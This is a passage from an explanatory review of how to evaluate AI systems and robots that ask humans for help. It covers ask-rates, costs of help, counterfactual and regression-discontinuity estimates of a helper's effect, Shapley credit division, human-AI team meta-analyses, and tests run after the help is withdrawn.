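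A learner with a low ask-rate may know the answers, or it may be guessing without telling anyone. *ConformalNL2LTL* calibrated its system on delivery and transport instructions, then tested it on other kinds, such as relaying messages or greeting visitors. The success target was 95% in both cases, and the system could consult its second model.

| Instructions | Success | Symbols with user help | Instructions with user help |
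|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar | 79.5% | 0.37% | 3.5% |

The failure rate almost quadrupled, but the system requested hardly any more help. Even if every instruction that got help failed, at least 17% of the unfamiliar instructions must have failed without the user choosing any symbols. Some of these failures may have been visible, because the system stops when it has no valid option left. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the unfamiliar instructions because they come from a different source than the calibration examples.

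Evaluations should therefore always report the ask-rate with the error rate on cases where the learner didn't ask. In the running example, the learner asks on 40% of cases and gets 60 of the other 600 wrong, an error rate of 10%. For an agent that does long tasks, the equivalent is the share of tasks that failed without a request.

### Comparing learners at equal help and equal success

Most learners can ask more or less often if the developer moves a threshold, so a single ask-rate describes only one setting. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, plot the whole range. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the learner keeps, and *risk* is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk falls as the learner keeps fewer cases. For one-shot takeovers, with coverage $c$, risk $r$ and a helper who is right on a share $h$ of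 the handed-over cases, the team-score identity becomes

$$\text{team score} = c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,h.$$

The risk-coverage curve describes the learner's performance without a helper, and the formula turns it into a curve of success against ask-rate for a particular helper.

The learner in the running example, Learner C, is right on 70% of cases alone. A hypothetical Learner D is right on 80% alone but is worse than C at picking out the cases it will get wrong. The helper is right on 95% of the cases it receives, whichever cases those are.

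| Ask-rate | Coverage | C: risk | C: team score | D: risk | D: team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 83% | 17.5% | 85% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 92% | 15% | 89% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% | 95% | 12.5% | 92% |

To compare the learners at equal help, the evaluator reads across a row. D is ahead by 2 points at an ask-rate of 20%, and C is ahead by 3 points at 40%. To compare them at equal success, the evaluator picks a score and finds how much help each learner needs to reach it. C reaches 92% with 400 handed-over cases, and D needs 600. This second comparison is often more useful to a buyer with a quality standard to meet.

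Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which keeps the top-scoring options until their scores add up to a set total. They adjusted the simpler rule until its success rate in simulation matched KnowNo's, then ran 50 trials of each on a real robot that sorted toy food. The plans were right in 76% of trials under both rules. KnowNo needed help on 58% of steps and the simpler rule on 72%. The difference was smaller in the share of trials that needed help (92% against 100%), because almost every trial included at least one question.

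Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, plotted full curves of success rate and help rate by moving the threshold from nearly 0 to 0.7. Their method multiplies the model's score for each action by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. In real-world tests, their robot needed over 33% less help than earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. This is a relative reduction; a fall in the help rate from 60% to 40% would be a reduction of about 33%.

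They also summarized each curve by the area under it, which can hide where two curves cross. If straight lines join the points in the table, the average team score between ask-rates of 0% and 60% is 85.8% for C and 86.7% for D. If the range extends to 100%, where both score 95%, C leads by 89.5% to 89.4%. Because the ranking depends on the range, the report should include the curves.

### Putting a price on help

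A price for each piece of help turns success and help into one number. Danesh and colleagues do this in YRC-Bench, where an asking rule decides at each step whether a novice policy or an expert policy acts. They first run the expert alone and divide its average reward per episode, $\bar G$, by the average episode length, $\bar L$. This gives the expert's average reward per step, $\bar R = \bar G / \bar L$. Each step that the expert takes then costs $\alpha \bar R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a rule earns reward $G$ and uses the expert for $k$ steps, its score is

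$$S(\alpha) = G - \alpha\, k\, \bar R.$$

A rule that always calls the expert earns about $\bar G$ over $\bar L$ steps, so it scores about $(1-\alpha)\,\bar G$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is about zero, so a learner gets no credit for handing the whole task to the expert.

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, which makes $\bar R$ 0.2. The four rules below are invented.

| Rule | Reward | Expert steps | Score | At α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 |
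|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask rarely | 7 | 5 | 7 − α | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Ask often | 9 | 20 | 9 − 4α | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Always ask | 10 | 50 | 10 − 10α | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Always asking is best when α is below 1/6, asking often is best between 1/6 and 2/3, and asking rarely is best above 2/3. The ranking changes with α, even though each rule's behavior stays the same.

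Users will want different penalties for asking for help, so Danesh and colleagues score each rule at several values of the penalty, α, and report the area under the resulting curve. If a rule doesn't adapt to α, the curve is a straight line and the area depends only on the score at the middle value. In the table, the area from 0 to 1 equals the score at α = 0.5, so asking often scores highest, with 7. YRC-Bench uses six values from 1/6 to 1, with a middle of about 0.58, so the area ranks fixed rules the same way as their scores at that value. A user whose own α is far from 0.58 needs the separate scores.

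Whoever pays for the helper's time and bears the cost of mistakes should set the price of a question. Suppose each error costs £20, and Learners C and D each use the cheapest of the four ask-rates in the earlier table. C costs less if a question costs under £6. Above £6, D costs less, and its best policy is never to ask. A shop with a cheap call center might choose C, while a clinic whose only helper is a busy specialist might choose D. But the clinic's errors would also cost more, which raises the price at which D becomes the better choice. Evaluators should publish the price at which the ranking changes, or fix the price before they see any results, because a developer who sets it afterwards can pick one that favors their own system.

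The unit used to count help also matters. YRC-Bench applies a penalty for every step the expert takes, so a 20-step takeover is penalized 20 times as much as a single step. For a person who has to stop other work, the interruption may be the main burden, and 20 steps in a row may be much easier than 20 separate ones. Danesh and colleagues list the fixed penalty as a limitation because the real burden varies with the context and over time.

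### When more effort adds little

The CowPilot users took few steps and made a large difference, but users can also take many steps and make little difference. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had agents plan trips with a simulated user (GPT-4o) who knew the traveler's preferences and could search for information and edit the plan. They tested one design in which the agent simply worked with the user, and another that added a planning step in which the agent decided whether to collaborate at that point. The scores, out of 100, average how often a plan met common-sense requirements and how often it met the user's constraints.

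| Model | Agent alone | Simple design: first draft | Simple design: final plan | With planning step: first draft | With planning step: final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 5 points from working with the user, Llama gained less than 2, and GPT-4o scored lower than it did alone. Scores levelled off after about five rounds. In five of the eight combinations, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft, so the later rounds used the user's time without improving the plan. Shen and colleagues found in the logs that collaborating agents were more likely to get stuck repeating actions. All four models are now old, and the study covers only travel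 planning with simulated users.

The paper's main measure of success takes the best score from any round, so it can be higher than the final plan's score. With the planning step, GPT-4o's best plans averaged 54.4, above the 51.8 it scored alone, but its final plans averaged 49.2. A user can benefit from the best round only by recognizing it and stopping there. The paper also measures improvement by comparing the first draft with the best round, so the result can't be negative even when the plan gets worse. In their discussion, Shen and colleagues write that collaboration "consistently outperforms fully autonomous baselines", but three of the eight final plans scored below the agent working alone.

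They also estimated how much the score would fall if the user gave up after a set number of rounds without progress. Claude Sonnet 4's score would fall by 21% in the simple design and by 35% with the planning step, although the final plans' scores differed by less than a point. The user therefore needed more patience with the planning step to get about the same result, and neither the final score nor a count of questions would show this.

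## Estimating what the human changed and dividing the credit

In the running example, the helper answers 400 of the 1,000 cases in the learner's place. To find out how much this changed the results, the evaluator has to know what the learner would have answered on those cases. This is a counterfactual question, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Statisticians have worked on such questions for about a century, mostly to find out whether a medicine or policy had an effect.

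Their standard approach gives each case two *potential outcomes*, the result if the learner answers and the result if the helper does. The effect of handing the case to the helper is the helper's result minus the learner's. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the effect is +1 when the helper corrects an error, −1 when the helper replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. In a drug trial, doctors see only one of the two outcomes for each patient, because a patient can't both take the drug and go without it. Palomba and colleagues point out that AI evaluators can often see both, by running the model on a case that a person has also answered.

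### When the learner's unused answers are on record

The evaluator has the learner answer every case, including those it hands over, and saves each answer before the helper replies. The *effect on the handed-over cases* is the average of the individual effects over those cases. In the running example, suppose the helper's 20 errors are spread evenly, so that the helper is wrong on 5% of the cases the learner would have got right and 5% of those the learner would have got wrong.

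| | Helper right | Helper wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner would have been right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Learner would have been wrong | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The helper corrects 228 errors and introduces 8, so the effect is (228 − 8) / 400, or 55 percentage points. The second section's formula for paired results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 60 points.

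Most papers instead report the team score minus the solo score. The helper changes nothing on the kept cases, so this difference equals the effect on the handed-over cases times the ask-rate, as the first section showed. Here that is 55 × 0.4, or 22 points. A reader who knows only the team score, the solo score and the ask-rate can therefore recover the 55-point effect by dividing 22 by 0.4.

Both numbers are useful. The 22 points are the average gain over all the work, and the 55 points are the average gain per takeover, which matters to whoever pays for the helper's time. If a learner asked for help on 4% of cases and each takeover had the same effect, the overall gain would be only 2.2 points.

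The saved answers must be the ones the learner would have submitted without help. A language model that writes "I would ask a colleague" has given no answer, so the evaluator should tell it to commit to one and count a refusal as wrong. Training also matters because, as in the first section, a classifier that trains alongside a helper can end up worse than one trained to work alone. The effect on the handed-over cases compares this learner with and without help, so it doesn't show how the team compares with the learner that the developer would have built if no helper had been available.

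### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues applied the method to seven published systems that decide when to hand a case to a human. They used one synthetic dataset and four real ones, in which the human answers were existing annotator labels. The classifiers are small and of an older type, so the accuracy figures mainly illustrate the method. The table shows the most accurate system on each dataset, at the ask-rate where its team score was highest.

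| Data | Classifier alone | Human alone | Team | Target ask-rate | Effect on handed-over cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68.9% | 77.2% | 90.0% | 60% | +35.3 points |
| Photographs in ten classes | 93.9% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 20% | +20.0 points |
| Galaxy images | 84.3% | 74.3% | 85.6% | 20% | +6.8 points |
| Hate speech | 87.8% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 30% | +17.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.2% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 60% | +12.3 points |

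Only the galaxy result could easily be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but Palomba and colleagues tested 665 hypotheses and so required a p-value below 0.0000752. They conclude that handing over galaxies would not improve on full automation. The data show only that any benefit at low ask-rates was too small to establish with about 400 handed-over images. At ask-rates of 70% or more, handing over was clearly harmful, by 7 to 10 points per case. The "human" here was one annotator picked at random from 30, and the right answer was the majority view of all 30, which helps explain why a single annotator often did worse than the classifier.

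The effect per case and the team score can favor different ask-rates. These are the results of the best X-ray system at four settings.

| Target ask-rate | Team score | Effect on handed-over cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.1% | +8.0 points |
| 60% | 90.2% | +12.3 points |
| 40% | 88.5% | +14.9 points |
| 20% | 87.0% | +20.9 points |

As the system asks for help less often, it hands over only the cases where human help is most needed, and each takeover makes more difference. But it also answers more cases that the human would have handled better, so the team score falls once the ask-rate drops below 60%.

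A large effect can also be a sign of a bad classifier. With a target ask-rate of 20% on the X-rays, Asymmetric SoftMax had an effect of 88.7 points, over four times that of the best system. Its team score was only 63.2%, because its classifier alone was right on 51.2% of X-rays. Another of the seven systems, which trained its classifier without taking the human into account, had a classifier that was right on 84.8%. An evaluator should therefore never rank systems by the effect without showing the solo score.

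Since every handed-over case has its own effect, the evaluator can also average the effects within a group of people. Palomba and colleagues did this by sex for the X-rays. With the best system at a 20% ask-rate, handing over cases raised accuracy by a significant 26.2 points for male patients. Accuracy rose by 14.5 points for female patients, which didn't meet the study's strict threshold for significance. The pattern was similar at other ask-rates, and they conclude that the system "benefits male patients but not female patients".

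This conclusion goes too far. The estimate for female patients was positive at every ask-rate, and missing a very strict significance threshold is not evidence of no effect. The fair test is whether the two effects differ. The published p-values imply that the difference of 11.7 points has a standard error of about 7 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 26. Two of the other six systems did show significant benefits for female patients, but their classifiers alone were right on only 51% and 68% of X-rays, which left the human more errors to correct. A hospital with these results would have good reason to collect more data on female patients, but it couldn't yet say that the system fails them.

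### When the unused answers are missing

Sometimes the evaluator can't get the learner's answers on the handed-over cases. Running the model may be expensive or have side effects, or its owner may refuse to release answers the system never used. The team's results then give no information about the learner's accuracy on most of these cases, and only some about the borderline ones.

Many learners compute an *asking score* for each case and hand over every case that scores above a threshold. A case just above the threshold and a case just below it are almost alike, yet the helper answers one and the learner answers the other. If accuracy jumps at the threshold, the jump estimates the effect of the takeover there. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*. It dates from a 1960 study of whether public recognition helped students win scholarships. Let $A(k)$ be the share of right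 outputs among cases with asking score $k$, and let $t$ be the threshold. The estimate is

$$\tau_t = \lim_{k \to t^+} A(k) - \lim_{k \to t^-} A(k),$$

the accuracy just above the threshold minus the accuracy just below it. In practice, the evaluator fits a line to the results on each side and compares the two lines where they meet the threshold.

The method assumes that accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold if the learner answered the cases on both sides, and likewise if the helper did. This continuity assumption fails if something else also changes at the threshold. For example, the hospital might order a second scan for every referred patient, or a doctor might take more care with a case because the system has flagged it. The assumption can also fail if someone who knows the rule adjusts the scores to push particular cases over the threshold.

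In the running example, a borderline estimate is far from the average effect. Learner C's error rates at several ask-rates, given in the previous section, imply that it would be right on 50% of the 200 handed-over cases nearest the threshold and on 80% of the 200 kept cases nearest it. If it is right on 65% exactly at the threshold, and the helper is right on 95%, the effect there is 30 points. An evaluator who mistook this for the average effect would multiply it by 0.4, credit the helper with 12 points instead of 22, and estimate the learner's solo score at 80% instead of 70%.

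The estimate is also imprecise, because few cases lie close to the threshold. With 50 cases on each side, the 95% interval around the 30 points would be about ±15 points. Wider bands contain more cases but bias the estimate. If the evaluator simply compared the 200 nearest cases on each side, accuracy would be 95% above the threshold and 80% below it, giving an estimated effect of 15 points, half the true value.

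Borderline and average effects can have opposite signs. On the synthetic data, with a target ask-rate of 80%, the best system's handovers to the human raised accuracy by 19.9 points on average but lowered it by 35.6 points at the threshold. The human helped greatly on most of the handed-over cases but did worse than the classifier on the borderline ones, so the system was asking too often. When it asked on 60% of cases instead, its team score rose from 84.6% to 90.0%.

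The borderline effect is therefore most useful for setting the threshold. If it is positive, handing over slightly more cases should raise the team score, and if it is negative, handing over slightly fewer should. At the best threshold it should be close to zero, because the learner and the helper are then equally good on the borderline cases. An auditor who found an effect near zero might wrongly conclude that the helper is useless, when in fact the developer has set the threshold well.

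On the real datasets, most of the estimates that Palomba and colleagues obtained this way were not significant. For the best X-ray system, the estimates ranged from −47 to +17 points over nine thresholds, and none passed the strict test. The X-ray test set had fewer than 900 images. The galaxy data gave several significant negative estimates, but the researchers also found significant jumps in accuracy at false thresholds, where the same party answers on both sides and accuracy shouldn't jump. The asking scores for the galaxies were bunched around one value, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy. Checks at false thresholds can expose a violation of the continuity assumption, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

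An evaluator can often get better evidence than a single threshold provides. Suppose a hospital refers 40% of its scans to doctors for six months and then 20%, with the same model and similar doctors and patients. Scans with scores between the two thresholds went to doctors in the first period and to the model in the second, so comparing the periods gives the effect of referral over that whole range. If running the learner is possible but expensive, the evaluator can run it on a random sample of the handed-over cases. In the running example, a sample of 100 of the 400 cases would estimate the learner's accuracy on them to within about 10 points and its solo score to within about 4. Such a sample is far more informative than regression discontinuity and needs no continuity assumption. The evaluator only has to record the model's answers, so doctors can still decide these cases in live medical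 use, where letting the model decide might be unethical.

### Tasks with many steps

These calculations all assume that handing over one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which is false for the steps of a single task. Suppose an agent is planning a trip and the helper chooses the flight at step 3. Every later step then depends on that flight, so we can't tell from a record of the flight the agent would have chosen how the trip would have turned out.

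The evaluator can avoid the problem by treating the whole task as one case and comparing runs with and without a helper. This gives the total effect of having help, but not the effect of a single takeover. To measure that, the evaluator saves the state of the environment when the learner asks for help, then continues from that point several times with the answer and several times without it. The difference in success rates is the effect of that help. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train teams of AI agents, where each agent's credit is the reward for the run minus the reward without that agent.

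Even this effect depends on who does the other steps. In the ten-step task from the second section, which fails if any step fails, the learner gets each step right 80% of the time and the helper always does. If the helper takes over one step, the completion rate rises from 10.7% to 13.4% when the learner does the other nine, but from 80% to 100% when the helper is already doing them. The evaluator therefore has to report who did the remaining steps. Small effects also take many runs to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.7-point rise in the first case, the evaluator would need about 2,300 runs with the help and as many without it.

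### Dividing the credit

People often want a single figure for how much of the result was the AI's own work. This is difficult because, as in the ten-step task, the value of a contribution can depend on what the others have already done. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, accounts for this by averaging how much the score rises when a member joins the team, over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

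*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists four conditions for dividing credit, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The credits must add up to the team's total. Two members who always add the same amount must get the same credit, and a member who never adds anything must get none. If the total is the sum of two separate scores, each member's credit must be the sum of their credits for each score.

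With one learner and one human, there are only two orders. The calculation needs the score of each alone, the score of the two together, and the score with neither. In the running example, the learner alone scores 0.70, the human alone scores 0.95, and the two together score 0.92. Suppose the score with neither is 0.

| Order | Learner adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learner joins first | 0.70 | 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 |
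| Human joins first | 0.92 − 0.95 = −0.03 | 0.95 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.335 | 0.585 |

The credits add up to 0.92, and the learner gets 36% of that. But if each case is a yes-or-no question, guessing would score 0.5, and we could just as reasonably divide only the gain over guessing. The learner then adds 0.20 when it joins first and still lowers the score by 0.03 when it joins second, so its credit is 0.085. The human's credit is (0.45 + 0.22) / 2, or 0.335, and the two credits add up to the gain of 0.42. The learner's share falls to 20%, although its answers and the human's are the same as before.

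The shares depend on the starting score. For a four-option test, that could be 0.25, the expected score from guessing. A company that already has software scoring 0.70 might count only improvements over 0.70.

| Score with neither | Learner's credit | Human's credit | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.335 | 0.585 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.460 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.335 | 20% |
| 0.70 | −0.015 | 0.235 | −7% |

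Negative shares are legitimate. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which divides credit among language-model agents, assigns them to agents that make the system worse. But a negative share here would be a strange way to describe a learner that gets 700 of 1,000 cases right.

The percentage therefore depends on the chosen zero point. The differences between runs are the same whatever a guess would score, with the team 22 points better than the learner alone and 3 points worse than the human alone. A developer who wants to report high autonomy can choose a zero point that produces it, so a reader who sees a claim like "the AI did 36% of the work" should ask for the scores behind it.

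The Shapley value also credits the human with points that the learner earned. When the human joins second, the 22 points include 12 that came from the learner choosing well which cases to hand over. All 22 count towards the human's average because the calculation has only two players, and the learner's asking rule isn't one of them.

Averaging over orders may not be the best way to assign credit when training agents. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared an approximate Shapley value with a simpler measure, the difference between the team's score with and without each member. The simpler measure did better on the strictest tests, which the paper attributes to the Shapley value spreading credit too thinly over many combinations. This result is about training, so it doesn't establish that either measure is right for an evaluation.

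### Comparing the team with its better member

The learner in the running example gains 22 points from the human, but the human loses 3 points by working with the learner. The human alone gets 950 cases right and the team gets 920. The loss comes from the 600 cases that the learner keeps, where it is right on 90% and the human would have been right on 95%. With $q$ for the ask-rate, $a_K$ for the learner's accuracy on the kept cases and $h_K$ for the human's accuracy on the same cases,

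$$\text{team score} - \text{human alone} = (1-q)\,(a_K - h_K) = 0.6 \times (0.90 - 0.95) = -3 \text{ points}.$$

The team can beat the human only if the learner keeps cases on which it is more accurate than the human. If this learner kept only the 400 cases it was most confident about, it would get 95% of them right, and the team would be as accurate as the human.

The pairing can still be worthwhile, because the human answers 400 cases instead of 1,000, though the team makes 30 more errors. If each error costs £20, as in the previous section, the extra errors cost £600, and the pairing saves money whenever a human answer costs more than £1. But a developer who claims that the team is more accurate than either member needs both solo scores. All five teams in Palomba and colleagues' first results table outscored the better of the classifier and the human, by 1.3 to 12.8 points. These margins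 are probably somewhat too high, because the table shows the best system and ask-rate for each dataset, chosen using the same data that produced the scores.

A large review suggests that such gains are uncommon when people work with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The review expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

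The human-AI combination did better than the human alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is slightly too high when the human and the AI are about equally good, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been inflated by chance. This could explain a little of the negative result, though the average loss was largest where the AI was better than the human.

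In experiments where the AI was better than the human, the combination performed worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54, but where the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46. One study in the review shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
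| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice. When judging hotel reviews, people often overruled an AI that was more accurate than they were.

The result applies only indirectly to a learner that hands cases to a human. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the human made the final decision, so the AI was the helper. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average was positive (0.22), but it comes from four comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The AI systems are also old now. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

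Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions with this feedback. The average *g* against the better member was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The results still give evaluators a reason to record how much practice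 the human had with the system and to report early and late trials separately.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The human and AI together again beat the human alone, by an average of 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is exploratory because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

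The agents may have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model, from another developer, agreed with 83% of the full-text inclusion decisions. In the cases where it disagreed, it couldn't get the full text.

The shortfall of 0.35 also comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments in the update that measured the AI alone. The other 397 can't show whether the combination beat the better of the human and the AI alone.

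## Testing the learner after the help is withdrawn

So far we have assumed that help can change the result of a case but not the learner. Many systems, however, learn from the help they get. Suppose a robot fumbles a plug, and its supervisor takes the controls and pushes the plug into the socket. The attempt now counts as a success, and the robot also trains on the correction, so it may do better next time. A single correction can therefore be both *test help*, which changes the outcome of the current attempt, and *training help*, which changes the learner and still has an effect after the supervisor leaves.

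A learning curve recorded while a supervisor intervenes combines the robot's own performance with the supervisor's help. Suppose the supervisor rescues 90% of the attempts that the robot would otherwise fail. If the robot's success rate alone improves from 30% to 70%, the success rate on the curve rises only from 93% to 97%.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) note this problem in one of the figures in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HIL-SERL, trains a robot arm by reinforcement learning while a person can take over with a 3D mouse. They compare it with HG-DAgger, an older method in which the robot imitates the person's corrections. People intervened often in the HG-DAgger runs and their interventions led to successes, so the robot's true success rate was probably lower than the plotted curve. Luo, Xu and colleagues also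 advise against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these make the training algorithm overestimate how promising the robot's situation was.

Some researchers, including Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ReF-HIL*, count only the attempts that succeed without intervention. This can underestimate the learner, which might have recovered without the supervisor. Suppose that in 100 attempts, 55 succeed without intervention, 5 fail without intervention, and the supervisor steps in on the other 40. The learner's success rate without help would then be between 55% and 95%.

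### The withdrawal test

To find out what the learner can do alone, the evaluator stops its training, removes the helper and any way of asking for help, and tests it on new cases, since the helper may have supplied the answers to old ones during training. To find out what the help contributed, the evaluator trains a second learner from the same starting point for an equal time without help, and gives it the same test. Without this comparison, the evaluator can't tell the benefit of help from the benefit of practice.

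The report should list any human work that continues during the test. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which trains a robot model to make espresso, fold laundry, and assemble boxes, relies on people to judge outcomes, intervene, and reset the scene between attempts. A robot tested without interventions may still need someone to put the laundry back in a heap before the next attempt.

A full test takes time away from training, so developers may want a quicker check to run during training. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) built short checks into a robot arm's training. At intervals, their system turns off its automated helpers for a set number of steps. The robot passes if it moves far enough along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the unassisted period gets longer. Lin and colleagues don't count a pass as success on the task,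 which is sensible because the check may cover only part of an attempt and may start from a position the robot reached with help.

### Training help and test help in one table

Testing two learners with and without help gives four scores. The learner in the running example scores 92% with its helper and 70% alone. Suppose it also had the helper during training, while a copy trained for the same time without one. The copy scores 78% alone. When it can use the same helper in the test, it hands over 200 cases. The helper gets 190 of these right, while the copy would have got 120 right, so the copy's score rises to 85%.

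| | Tested with help | Tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with help | 92% | 70% |
| Trained without help | 85% | 78% |

Test help adds 22 points to the score of the learner in the top row and 7 points to that of its copy. The difference between the rows is the effect of training help, which raises the score by 7 points if the helper is present in the test and lowers it by 8 if the helper is absent. Which learner is better therefore depends on whether the helper will stay. Even with the helper present, the learner in the top row needs twice as many takeovers as its copy.

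Developers often record each learner's score under the conditions it trained in. Here, the learner trained with help would score 92% and the learner trained alone would score 78%. That 14-point gap combines a 22-point gain from help during the test with an 8-point loss from training with a helper, so it doesn't measure the effect of training with help. The 2018 navigation study can't separate these effects either.

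Help during training might do harm if the helper takes over the situations that the learner most needs to practice. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) found this effect in a very simple learner. The learner played the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with three disks and 27 possible positions. In one condition, an expert program made the best move on every second turn.

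At first, the learner needed about 100 moves to finish alone and about 10 with the expert. After 400 practice games, the learner without help had overtaken the pair. It reached the best solution after 1,000 games, while the learner with the expert took 3,000. Bennetot and colleagues suggest that the expert's good moves kept the learner from exploring some positions. The expert was still playing when they recorded the pair's scores, so at least part of the pair's early lead came from the expert's help during the test. The learner that practised with the expert might have been further behind if it had been tested alone.

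### Learners that ask during training

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The learner could query an oracle for the right action. Under their selective rule, it did so only when its progress stalled or reversed. They compared this rule with no oracle, random queries and a query at every step.

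| Training condition | Success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 61% | 0 |
| Random queries | 100% | 0.63 |
| Selective queries | 100% | 0.66 |
| Always query | 100% | 1.33 |

The selective rule used half as many queries as always querying, which Muraleedharan and J H present as their main result. But random querying used slightly fewer queries than the selective rule, with the same success rate, so choosing when to ask made no measurable difference to the final result. They say the task was simple enough that help was about equally useful at many different moments. They also report that learning was more stable with the selective rule, but leave a comparison over several training runs to future work.

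The rise from 61% to 100% may also come mostly from help during the test. In the paper's algorithm, the oracle's action replaces the learner's whenever the learner asks. The always-query learner asked at every step and averaged 1.33 queries per success, so an episode apparently lasted little more than one step. If episodes were about as long under the selective rule, the oracle made around half of the moves. The paper reports no test with the oracle switched off, so we don't know whether the learner could pick up the cube more than 61% of the time on its own.

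An older study, *Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), did switch the help off before the final test. It trained learners on small simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or finding a key to open a door. During training, the learner could ask an adviser, usually another trained program, which action to take. The study then removed the part of the learner that asks, to check that it had learned the task and not merely to rely on the adviser. These are the final scores on two of the eight tasks, with the standard deviation over ten trials.

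| Help during training | Spacecraft landing | Key and door, largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 264 ± 17 | 0.80 ± 0.23 |
| When the learner's preferences among actions were weak | 255 ± 47 | 0.90 ± 0.12 |
| At every step | 279 ± 14 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| When the learned asking rule chose | 274 ± 18 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |

On the maze, the learner did better than the unhelped learner after the adviser left, so it had evidently kept something from the advice. The 10-point gain on spacecraft landing is small compared with the variation between trials. On three versions of a pole-balancing task, all four of these learners scored 500 in every trial, so the final test couldn't distinguish them.

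The paper's figures for learning speed are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues measured it during training, when the adviser's actions counted towards the score. On average, learners with the learned asking rule needed about 20% as many steps as unhelped learners to reach the unhelped learners' best score. Some of this fivefold speed-up therefore came from the adviser's actions raising the score directly, and that share was probably larger early in training, when the learner asked for help more often.

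Liu and colleagues also recruited ten people as advisers on a medium-sized maze. Learners with weaker advisers did worse early on, but all the learners eventually did well. The advisers often lost concentration as the session went on and gave some wrong answers, and the scores dipped slightly towards the end. These results are reported only as training curves, with the advisers still taking part, so we can't tell whether the wrong advice made the learners worse or only lowered their scores on the attempts in which they received it.

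### Robots tested without a supervisor

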